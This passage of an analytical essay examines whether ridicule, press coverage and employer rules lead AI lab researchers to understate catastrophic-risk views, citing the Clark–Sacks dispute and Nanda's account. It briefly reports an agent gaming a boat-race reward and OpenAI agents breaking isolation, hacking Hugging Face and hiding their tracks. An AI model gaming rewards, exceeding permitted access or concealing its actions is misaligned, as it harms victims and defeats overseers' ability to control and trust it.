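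None of these surveys and statements records what happens to the careers of researchers who speak up. A study could test this by comparing how often people get job interviews when they have similar publications but differ in what they have said publicly about catastrophe. Peer review needs a separate test because the large machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, while hiring committees know the candidate's name and can read everything the candidate has posted. A penalty in peer review would therefore fall on papers that discuss catastrophic risk, not on authors known for worrying about it. To test for one, a researcher could give two groups of reviewers the same experiment, with an introduction about losing control of AI for one group and about ordinary reliability for the other, and compare the scores.

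## Does ridicule from accelerationists and politicians silence researchers?

Accelerationists and, since 2025, senior officials in Washington have openly disapproved of people who talk about extinction, whereas disapproval at a machine learning conference can be hard to detect. Their ridicule is therefore easy to document, but it is much harder to show that it has changed what anyone at a frontier lab says.

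### The case for going faster

A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, a play on the name effective altruism, in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the first reactions as a mix of approval, criticism and bafflement. Jezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

Two months later, he and another pseudonymous user set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). Starting from physics, they argue that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy, and that this tendency produced life, then intelligence, then markets. They regard capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whoever finds a use for them. They think governments do this less well because officials have incomplete information and simple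 models, and a fault at the top spreads to everything below.

Accelerationists base their argument against regulation on the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. They infer that a society improves fastest when people can try many different things, and that heavy regulation slows it down by reducing the variety. This reasoning works well for ordinary products, because when a start-up goes bankrupt its rivals can learn from the mistake. But selection improves a population by discarding failures, which requires something to survive each one, so the reasoning doesn't apply to failures that would cause human extinction.

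Jezos and bayeslord also reply to "AGI alarmists", writing that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that humans would never have existed if earlier species had been able to prevent their own replacement. A person who believes this could agree with a doomer about what will happen and disagree only about whether it would be bad. One reader answered with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nitrogen to the soil.

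Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a case with wider appeal in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He names three sources of economic growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, only technology can keep living standards rising. Technology has already relieved hunger, darkness and cold, and he expects AI to reduce deaths from many common causes. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented had it not been blocked "a form of murder". His main historical example is nuclear power. He thinks the West failed to build it because of excessive caution, and that this was perhaps the West's worst mistake in his lifetime.

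Andreessen is right that caution can kill people, and that its victims are easy to overlook. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a fifth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 12 million deaths, or 0.15% of the 8 billion people now alive. But even if we ignore future generations, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, the threshold would still be only 0.75 points.

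The accelerationists' case depends on the risk of extinction being tiny, or on delay being nearly useless at reducing it. Most accelerationists believe the risk is tiny, and many add that competing companies would handle any danger better than a regulator. A lab researcher who gives a p(doom) of 10% is therefore disputing a premise of their case. Accelerationists could respond by offering evidence that the estimate is wrong or by attacking the researcher.

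### How "doomer" became an insult

Accelerationists called people who worried about AI "doomers" and "decels", short for "decelerationists". "Doomer" was already in use for people who expected climate change or oil shortages to end civilisation. Neither Andreessen's manifesto nor the e/acc notes contain the word.

The manifesto, however, treats worry about risk as a personal failing. Although Andreessen writes that his enemies "are not bad people – but rather bad ideas", he puts "existential risk" first in a list of names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign", and says the people taken in by it suffer from *ressentiment*, a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage. An opponent can try to disprove a researcher's claim that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, but the researcher can't run an experiment to disprove a charge of bitterness.

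Jasmine Sun, a writer who studies the culture of San Francisco's AI community, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that it was "somewhat true" that "doomer" was the lowest-status label a person could have in Silicon Valley, a claim the interviewer attributed to her earlier writing. She said the valley's factions disagree about a great deal, but most of them believe that technological progress is good and has made the world rich. Anyone who wants to slow AI down appears to reject that belief, so others see them as pessimistic and "low agency", the sort of person who would have tried to prevent the Industrial Revolution and stayed on the farm.

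In Washington, "doomer" also has a partisan meaning, and Sun calls it an "extremely effective insult" in policy debates. Sun says that Andreessen and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became the White House's "AI czar", use it especially loosely, and that they are teaching the American right to associate AI safety with "woke" regulators who want Facebook to censor conservatives. An official who has never heard of alignment can then dismiss a warning because of who seems to be giving it.

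An investor who looks down on doomers can refuse to fund a researcher's start-up, a founder with the same view can refuse to hire the researcher, and an official can ignore their advice or take a government contract elsewhere. But most of these threats affect people who plan to leave a lab or who represent it in public, since someone who expects to spend the next five years doing research at Anthropic needs very little from a venture capitalist.

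Sun says the stigma is weaker inside the labs because many people there are doomers by Silicon Valley's standards. In off-the-record conversations, she found that it was not unusual for lab researchers to estimate a 10% chance of AI killing everybody. Famous scientists such as Hinton have also given technical safety work prestige. She thinks a safety researcher may "get made fun of a little bit by Marc Andreessen" while colleagues respect the work. She worries more about people in policy and journalism, who also face mockery if they believe in existential risk and have fewer institutions to support them.

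### Jack Clark and David Sacks

On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former technology journalist, published a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley (Clark 2025, *Import AI 431*). He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only a pile of clothes on a chair, but when we turn on the light, Clark said, we find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He called himself an optimist about how far AI would go and about people's ability to align it, but he was also "deeply afraid".

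Clark gave reasons for the fear. In 2016, when he and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, they published a video of an AI agent that was supposed to win a boat race. Instead, it went in circles and repeatedly set itself on fire, because that scored more points. Clark saw the same problem in language models, whose training rewards only approximate what people want. He also pointed out that AI systems had begun to write parts of the tools used to build their successors, though he added that they were not yet improving themselves.

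Clark gave no p(doom) in the speech and said very little about policy. He wanted people in AI to be more honest about their feelings, and he wanted the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He also said some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade everyone that AI was just a tool.

Sacks replied the next day on X, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He used "regulatory capture" to mean that Anthropic was using fear to get rules that it could easily follow and smaller competitors could not.

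Calling someone a doomer implies that they sincerely believe in an exaggerated danger, whereas accusing a company of spreading fear for profit implies that it may not believe in the danger at all. Someone who faces both accusations has no good answer. Clark would sound like a doomer if he repeated that he is afraid, but sounding calmer would look like admitting that he had exaggerated.

Several people with no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic thought that Clark meant what he said. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a fierce critic of Sacks, collected some of their posts in *AI #138 Part 2*. An employee of the rival lab OpenAI who posts as Roon wrote that "it's obvious they are sincere". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued that nobody would publish something so strange to ordinary readers without believing it. Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, who had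 spent years covering companies and their spin, also judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Clark and Amodei weren't faking.

The claim about start-ups is easier to check. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts any company with annual revenue under $500 million, an exemption Anthropic had proposed in an early version, so it would be a poor way to hurt start-ups. According to Mowshowitz, Sacks had praised SB 53 a week earlier as a possible model for national legislation. Anthropic could still benefit from public fear in other ways, for instance if worried customers prefer a company that seems careful, so the details of SB 53 don't settle the question of Anthropic's motives.

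Clark answered Sacks politely in a series of posts. He wrote that working with start-ups had shaped Anthropic's views on regulation, compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and offered to work with Sacks's team. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas.

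A week later Anthropic's chief executive published a longer reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He agreed strongly with Vice President JD Vance's remarks on AI, mentioned a $200 million agreement with the Department of War, and recalled that Anthropic had praised President Trump's AI Action Plan. He also defended the company against the charge that its models were politically biased, and 404 Media ran a headline about Anthropic promising the administration that its AI was not woke. He promised to keep being "honest and straightforward" but did not mention extinction or loss of control.

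Within eight days, Anthropic's leaders had gone from saying "deeply afraid" to discussing food labels and government contracts. This change of emphasis is what one would expect if ridicule worked. But Sacks had accused them of harming start-ups through regulation, so it was natural for their reply to address those subjects. Clark asked for transparency in both the speech and the reply, and neither he nor Amodei took back anything in the speech. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic has often been too cautious in public, says the company had always spoken to the government in this conciliatory way. Anthropic was also selling its products to the government, and a wish to keep that customer would explain the tone at least as well as embarrassment would.

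### Amodei's anger and Huang's complaint

Amodei had already objected to the label on a podcast in July 2025, saying, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that he explained his anger by talking about his father, who died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could then cure about half the time. Three or four years later the cure rate was around 95%. Amodei therefore knows from experience that people die when progress is delayed, which is Andreessen's main argument. He said he warned about the risks because the world could be so good if people got everything right, and that Anthropic had often described the benefits of AI better than the accelerationists had.

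In the same interview, Amodei separated himself from people more worried than he was. He called the argument that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense" and described such positions as "intellectually and morally unserious". He runs a company whose purpose is to build advanced AI safely, so he would presumably reject that argument even if nobody had ever insulted him. Fear of being taken for a doomer would also give him a motive to criticise doomers, but in the same year he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, which suggests he wasn't trying hard to avoid the label.

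Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, is one of the best-known critics of such warnings. His disagreement with Amodei began over jobs. TechSpot reports that in June 2025 Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, after Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. On a podcast in January 2026, Huang complained that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative", which he also called a "science fiction narrative".

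Huang's position is more moderate than these phrases suggest. According to PC Gamer, he accepted that "a lot of very sensible things are being said" and said he didn't know whether the warnings were an attempt at regulatory capture. He argued that if 90% of what people hear about AI is doom, they will be too frightened to make the investments that would make it safer and more useful. Nvidia profits from those investments, but his argument doesn't depend on calling anyone insincere or bitter.

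By the spring, Huang was criticizing the character of some executives, saying that they acquire a God complex and "before you know it you know everything" (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). He called it "ridiculous" to scare people with claims that AI would threaten humanity's existence, destroy democracy or eliminate half of entry-level jobs. His evidence, that AI creates jobs and that demand for software engineers is rising, concerns only the third of these predictions. Anyone who accepts his whole argument will think that hiring figures have discredited worries about extinction.

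### After the attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he had written about existential risk on Substack and reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development.

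The attack raised the charge that people who warn of extinction incite violence, which is more serious than the charge of pessimism or greed. Someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone on Earth may see attacking its chief executive as the lesser evil. Even Transformer, which is sympathetic to AI safety, described this reasoning. It suggested that the attack may have been foreseeable, because safety advocates had raised the alarm before building a political movement that could give frightened people something useful to do.

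PauseAI replied that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Transformer defended the warnings by comparing them with warnings about climate change. Activists have told the public for decades that global warming threatens civilisation, but this has not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. Political organising may even prevent violence by giving angry people another outlet.

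The comparison is good evidence that alarming messages do not routinely turn listeners violent, but it doesn't rule out rare cases. A message that reaches 100 million people and moves one in ten million to violence produces ten attackers. But any serious warning about a powerful company carries some of this risk, and the risk has no bearing on whether the warning is true. Extinction was also far from the only grievance. Many of the people who celebrated the attack online had no connection to AI safety, and the journalist Brian Merchant thought they saw AI executives as unaccountable billionaires.

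Safety organisations have punished violent language themselves. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording. The center shared his concern about extinction but objected to the talk of arson.

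Accusations of incitement may sway lab researchers more than mockery does. A researcher who doesn't care what Andreessen thinks may still worry that public warnings will lead someone to burn down a colleague's house. If that researcher drops the word "extinction" from a talk to protect people rather than to save face, the public still hears less concern than the researcher feels. An outside observer who noticed the change would have trouble telling which motive was behind it.

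### Does anybody back down?

Showing that ridicule led a researcher to understate a view requires a statement from before the ridicule, a milder one from after it, and some reason to think the researcher's private view hadn't changed. Amodei's record offers the longest comparison, and it doesn't fit this pattern. Three months after his conciliatory statement, he published an essay meant to "jolt people awake" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He wrote that the coming years would be "impossibly hard" and that the money to be made from AI was a trap because it made the technology so difficult to restrain.

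Even so, the essay did not satisfy people who wanted Amodei to be blunter. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz praised him for stating his views but thought he caricatured those who were more worried. Mowshowitz summed up the essay's message as a warning that AI might kill everyone, along with advice not to take this too seriously or say it too plainly. If that is a fair reading, Amodei may be careful to keep his distance from the doomers even when he warns about the risk. He may also simply disagree with them. Mowshowitz is much more pessimistic than Amodei, so an accurate statement of Amodei's views would probably sound too mild to him.

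Amodei's moderation has not won over his critics. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 Sacks was still accusing him of regulatory capture, and that another critic blamed him for the public's hostility to AI and asked him to present it more positively. This fits Kuran's assumption that people who take a position between two camps get no reputational reward. If accelerationists keep attacking Amodei no matter how politely he speaks, he gains little by softening his message for them.

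Attacks can also bring rewards from other audiences. After Sacks's post, people at competing institutions publicly vouched for Clark's honesty, and the speech reached many readers who would never have opened his newsletter. Among colleagues who distrust Sacks, being attacked by him may even raise a researcher's standing. That gives the researcher a reason to repeat the warning, and they might state it more strongly than they believe it to show that they aren't intimidated. But Clark called for honesty before Sacks attacked him, so he can't have been reacting to that attack, and Amodei may have planned his essay long before October.

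Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, from late 2025, is the fullest look at how worried people responded to official scorn. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users that August, Sacks declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that events had "effectively proven wrong" the idea of imminent AGI. The article describes interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, who remained committed to their cause. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called the two officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

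Most of the interviewees said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. They had just watched a much-promoted model fall short of expectations, which is a good reason to revise a forecast, though an accelerationist might call the change a retreat under pressure. The interviews are also weak evidence about lab employees, because the best-known participants, such as Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, work outside the companies and have secure reputations. And a journalist looking for prominent doomers will not find anyone whom ridicule has silenced.

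Criticism can also change what people say because it is partly right. After Sacks attacked Clark, Krishnan, a White House adviser, wrote a more careful post asking safety organisations how many of their employees had a p(doom) below 10%, and why they didn't talk more to people who used AI in ordinary jobs. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Sacks had irritated, conceded to Krishnan that parts of the field had relied too much on very short timelines and very high estimates of doom. If Krishnan's criticism persuaded him to use lower estimates, someone who counted only his public statements might wrongly conclude that the White House had intimidated him.

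Clark and Amodei are poor guides to what a junior researcher would do. They helped found their company, and no investor or official can easily end their careers, though unlike a junior researcher they answer for the company's contracts. The 1,171 lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 are a better guide. They signed after Sacks, Huang and others had spent a year deriding such concerns, and their number suggests that ridicule has not made it shameful to express concern inside the labs. But they signed a mild statement in a large group, so each took less risk than a lone researcher who posts a p(doom) of 30% while trying to raise money for a start-up.

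Sun thinks the stigma mainly affects which jobs young people choose. She describes a fashion for "vice signaling", in which founders advertise their lack of scruples. One company, Cluely, used the slogan "Cheat on everything". If recklessness looks cool and caution embarrassing, some people who would have gone into AI safety will build products instead. They may never form a view on extinction or have any reason to speak about it. So ridicule could lead to fewer public warnings even if everyone who gives one says exactly what they think.

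## How does the press treat researchers who voice alarm?

Most people learn what lab researchers think about catastrophic risk from journalists, who decide whom to quote and how to describe them. Some journalists and commentators make fun of alarmed researchers, some call their warnings marketing, and many feature the warnings prominently because fear draws readers.

Mockery gives researchers a reason to say less. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball found it odd that the resignation of "a junior researcher" could start a political scramble, and called Coxon and Hubinger "mere foot soldiers". A young researcher who reads this may decide not to speak publicly until they are more senior.

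The accusation of marketing is harder to rebut, because each new warning sounds like more marketing. The accusation gives lab employees a reason to stay quiet, or to make a personal sacrifice to prove they are sincere. Coxon anticipated it in his resignation post, writing "This is not a marketing stunt".

Selective quotation can lead researchers who want to be quoted to give higher estimates of risk, and those who dread the headline to give none. Suppose a reporter interviews five researchers, who put the chance of extinction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, and quotes only the one who said 40%. Readers come away with a figure eight times the median, although all five researchers were candid.

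### The marketing charge

The idea behind the charge is older than ChatGPT. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. Such a critic believes a company's claims about how powerful its product is, but calls that power terrible instead of wonderful. When Vice introduced a podcast with Vinsel, it acknowledged that criti-hype was something "we're often fond of" at Motherboard, its technology site.

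In September 2026 the writer Richard Seymour applied the term to the labs' own staff in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He wrote that EA and AI safety forums had "long pustulated" with talk of p(doom), but said he didn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believed what they said. He had been blunter on X, where he called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a PR game, according to Leigh Phillips's reply to such arguments, Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). The magazine version is stronger because showing that the speakers are sincere doesn't refute it.

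One argument in the press is that researchers' alarm helps their labs raise money, whatever the researchers intend. On this view, the labs are spending enormous sums on a business that may never repay them, and investors will keep funding them only if they believe the technology is extraordinarily powerful. A researcher who says it could kill everyone implies that it is, and visible fear makes the implication more convincing.

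In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", since an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle your work emails. He points out that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed after prominent researchers and executives called for a pause in March 2023. But the products also improved a great deal in those years, so the timing doesn't show much about why investors put money in.

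Seymour adds that the danger gives the labs a reason to exist. The argument is that if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, conscientious people should do it first, and they need money to do so. A warning about extinction can then also serve as a request for funding, even when it comes from a researcher who would be glad if everyone stopped building it.

Serazio's own research suggests that the companies don't rely on fear when they advertise to the public. The themes he found in more than seventy AI commercials included efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and the ads he describes show AI organising book clubs and helping children write fan letters. Investors may respond to a different message. Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that the labs aimed their messages mainly at investors and technical recruits for their first five years, and that an executive who cared little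 about safety might pretend to care because the best researchers did. That would be overstatement in the strict sense, but by an executive rather than a researcher. When the same remarks reached the general public, she said, people were appalled.

She also recalled that the founders of DeepMind could hardly raise any money around 2010, because venture capitalists thought it was crazy to back scientists who talked about superintelligence and had no business plan. Grand claims about AI can only have become a selling point later, once investors found them believable.

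The charge of criti-hype also assumes that the warnings exaggerate what AI can do. Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers may find it useful to describe a model as wanting something, but he thinks they are wrong to treat this "goal" as a real cause that could produce further goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Phillips's article offers a reason to doubt that this matters much, because it describes a hack that was real whether or not the agents behind it had goals of their own. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, got onto the internet against instructions, worked together to hack Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks.

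Phillips grants that the sceptics have reason to be wary after cryptocurrency, the metaverse and a long series of failed prophecies of doom. But he points out that the story of the boy who cried wolf doesn't teach that there are no wolves. Some harsh critics of the industry also find it inadequate to dismiss the warnings as marketing. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer complain that criticism of AI has become preoccupied with exposing hype, including by "declaring AI doomerism advertising", and that this is a dangerously poor guide to what is going on.

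### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Seymour and others also accuse alarmed researchers of drawing attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing, and asks for research on these instead of "glorified press releases about existential risks". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that people and institutions have only so much attention. It also calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, and argues that work on today's problems would reduce the danger anyway.

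Exaggeration may also do direct harm. *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and to trust its wrong answers. On this view, a researcher who calls AI powerful enough to end the world could make a hospital more willing to buy it.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that doesn't work as its makers claim, describes how early drafts of the EU's AI Act treated software marketed as able to read emotions mainly as a tool for mass manipulation. Rules aimed at that remote danger would have missed more ordinary harms, such as the software misjudging job applicants. Campaigners got the drafters to concentrate on those harms instead. The case shows that a dramatic fear can distort a draft law, but that campaigners can correct the distortion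 before the law is final.

The best evidence on public attention suggests that warnings about catastrophic AI risk do not distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some of whom saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. According to the University of Zurich, people stayed alert to present harms even after reading apocalyptic warnings. Participants consistently gave priority to current threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

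The experiments had people read headlines in a survey, which is very different from living through months of coverage, and they didn't measure how editors divide their pages or legislators their time. But anyone who claims that talk of extinction makes the public forget about bias now needs evidence. Worried researchers can evidently expect some mockery even from a scholar whose findings help their case. When Hoes announced the result on social media, she called existential risk "sci-fi doom", in a post that *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes with irritation.

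### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander's blog post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 15, 2026) replied to the charge that AI companies' warnings are marketing. He distinguished three motives that cynics attribute to the companies: making the product sound impressive, distracting people from present harms, and persuading governments to ban smaller competitors. He called all three stories "clearly false", partly because he thought such plots would be incredibly dumb. The warnings have not spared the companies political trouble. By the time he wrote, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which the labs are trying to build.

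He first argues that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. He cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey, whose 1,580 respondents were mostly academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. He adds that Bengio was not at a major AI company when he took up activism in 2023, and that Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up or risked valuable equity when they left jobs at such companies. Meanwhile, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

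Some of these examples are weaker than Alexander suggests. He describes Hinton as unaffiliated, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak out. The survey figures show that many outsiders are worried, which is enough to refute the claim that the labs invented the danger. But the figures don't compare lab employees with academics, so they don't show that the two groups are equally worried.

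Alexander's second argument is that company leaders were afraid long before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei took part in a discussion of AI safety strategy in October 2013, when he was not working in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. Elon Musk's defenders had made the same kind of argument. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) rejects the claim that Musk issued warnings to sell his own AI, noting that he had donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the claim.

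What Amodei thought in 2013 can't have been meant to promote Anthropic's shares, because the company was founded eight years later. But an old and sincere belief can still be useful to a company, and a company can choose which of its employees' beliefs the public hears about. A lab's researchers might worry about both superintelligence and the treatment of the low-paid workers who label its data. If the press office approves interviews about superintelligence and turns down interviews about the workers, every published statement will be honest, but the public will get a distorted picture of what the staff worry about. Knowing what Amodei thought in 2013 doesn't help us detect this kind of selection.

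Selection by investors is also possible. In 2013, the people who thought AI would transform the world were the most likely to found companies that promised to transform it. Investors who wanted such companies would have funded sincere believers without anyone having to lie.

Comparing labs with independent experts could test what the labs emphasise as well as what they believe, and here the evidence is less favourable to Alexander. Many researchers outside the labs give substantial probabilities of extinction when asked, but few of those in the University College London survey raised it unprompted. A lab that made extinction its main message would be emphasising it more than the wider field does. It might have good reasons, such as knowing what its unreleased models can do or thinking that the worst outcome deserves the most attention. Alexander has shown that the fear is genuine and widely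 shared, but this does not answer the complaint about emphasis.

### Inside newsrooms

Critics disagree about whether journalists are too credulous or too suspicious. Ball thinks they are too credulous, and complains that the September 2026 warnings got extensive coverage while hardly anyone examined where the claims came from. When Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that a risk above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer likewise thinks the most extreme view of AI "has won the news cycle", and that predictions of extermination or utopia are "a dime a dozen" even in staid publications.

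Sun has the opposite complaint. When she writes about what AI can do, her editors nearly always ask, "But isn't it just marketing?", and tell her to add a caveat. She blames their experience with cryptocurrency, whose promoters promised to replace the world's financial system, but which led to many frauds. Journalists who felt misled then are determined not to be fooled again. She respects their suspicion of powerful companies, but thinks it should lead them to ask independent experts. If people with no financial stake also believe in a danger, as she says they do with cyberattacks and biological weapons, she thinks it is probably real.

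The question from Sun's editors is about what the technology can do, not whether it will kill everyone. But a reader who learns that a lab's account of its model may be marketing will have little trust in the same lab's account of the danger. Sun also says that belief in existential risk is "kind of low status in journalism". She has heard senior media figures dismiss Tarbell fellows, journalists supported by a nonprofit to report on AI, as shills for Anthropic or a Silicon Valley billionaire. Sun knows the business well, but this is only one person's account, and she gave it to an EA organisation that would sympathise.

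The two complaints may apply to different journalists. According to The Irish Times' *The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence* (2026), coverage has split: business and technology reporters follow the hype, while other writers settle into an "incurious scepticism". The mood also changes over time. Read's *The AI backlash backlash* describes a first cycle, lasting through most of 2023, when the loudest voices predicted chaos and transformation, followed by a backlash and then a backlash against that. By September 2026, alarm had respectable support even in the left-wing press, where Seymour's view was common. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) urged readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. A researcher who held the same view throughout could have met with awe, then ridicule, then awe again.

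The press also gives sceptics plenty of space, but mostly for short dismissals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that the media cover criticism of the extinction debate extensively, while hardly any scholars have worked it out in detail. This makes it difficult for a researcher to respond, because a columnist's aside about science fiction, unlike a detailed argument, leaves little to answer.

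Sun's most serious accusation is that Politico tried to "witch hunt" people in AI policy with any connection to EA fellowships. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the main article from Politico's coverage in autumn 2023. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of EA causes, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a fellow, and a fellow in a fourth senator's office had come straight from OpenAI. Critics told Politico that this was a conflict of interest and would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain AI companies now.

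"Witch hunt" seems too strong a term for this coverage. The public has a legitimate interest in who pays the people who help write its laws, especially when the funder has ties to companies those laws would regulate. Politico also printed Open Philanthropy's response that rules for the most advanced models would burden the big labs more than start-ups. But the reporting could still discourage people from speaking. It led readers to see concern about extinction as a sign of whose money someone had accepted, and one academic it quoted summed up the worry as "Terminator, blah blah blah". The coverage continued in 2025 or later, when the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traced $2.9 million of Open Philanthropy's money to the institute that places many of the fellows. A lab researcher who hopes to work in government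 might well avoid sounding like someone from that network.

### Avoiding the hit piece

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has described how the prospect of bad coverage affects what he says. In the comments on Ishual and Bagiński's LessWrong post *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, he says he believes large companies let employees talk to journalists only if they trust them not to say things that lead to hit pieces with titles like "safety researcher at company A said B!!!" He adds that these employees may hold "spicy" beliefs, as long as they are careful not to express them in that role.

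One way to be careful is to use jargon. Nanda's example is saying "self exfiltration" instead of "escape the data center". Both describe an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control, and specialists will understand them the same way. Newspaper readers will understand only the second, so reporters have little use for the first. The jargon is true and tells colleagues exactly what the speaker thinks, but it tells the public almost nothing. A count of false statements or lowered probabilities would miss this way of shading a message.

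Nanda says he tries to say only true things and avoids subjects where he can't say anything worthwhile. He also thinks audiences should assume that anyone speaking publicly for a large company is holding something back. He admitted to feeling "kinda sad" that people might draw wrong conclusions from his recent 80,000 Hours interview if they thought he was speaking his mind fully. Researchers rarely say so plainly that their public statements differ from their private views. Nanda had no obvious reason to make this up, since it makes him look less frank.

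It is less clear how much of Nanda's caution comes from the press, since he attributes much of it to his company's rules. Press offices often demand the right to edit a podcast before it comes out, and hosts tend to agree because they want to interview other employees later. An employee who causes trouble stops getting permission for interviews. Nanda thought dismissal was possible only for someone who kept giving inflammatory interviews against instructions, and even then he wasn't sure. So he mainly risks losing access to the media. He may not much mind hostile coverage, but his employer does, and it decides whether he can give more interviews.

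Hinton's career suggests that an employer can influence what a researcher says more than reporters do. He left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers of AI, and then faced at least as many journalists as before. If he had mainly feared headlines, resigning would not have helped. But he was already one of the most famous scientists in the field, and a younger researcher who left a lab would have more reason to worry about press coverage.

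Nanda says that companies object far more to unauthorised interviews than to a provocative post on X that goes viral. A researcher who is blunt on X but guarded in interviews is therefore more likely to be constrained by company rules than by fear of press coverage. One who is guarded in both may fear the coverage, because reporters quote posts as readily as interviews. For example, Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in a post on X, and newspapers soon repeated it.

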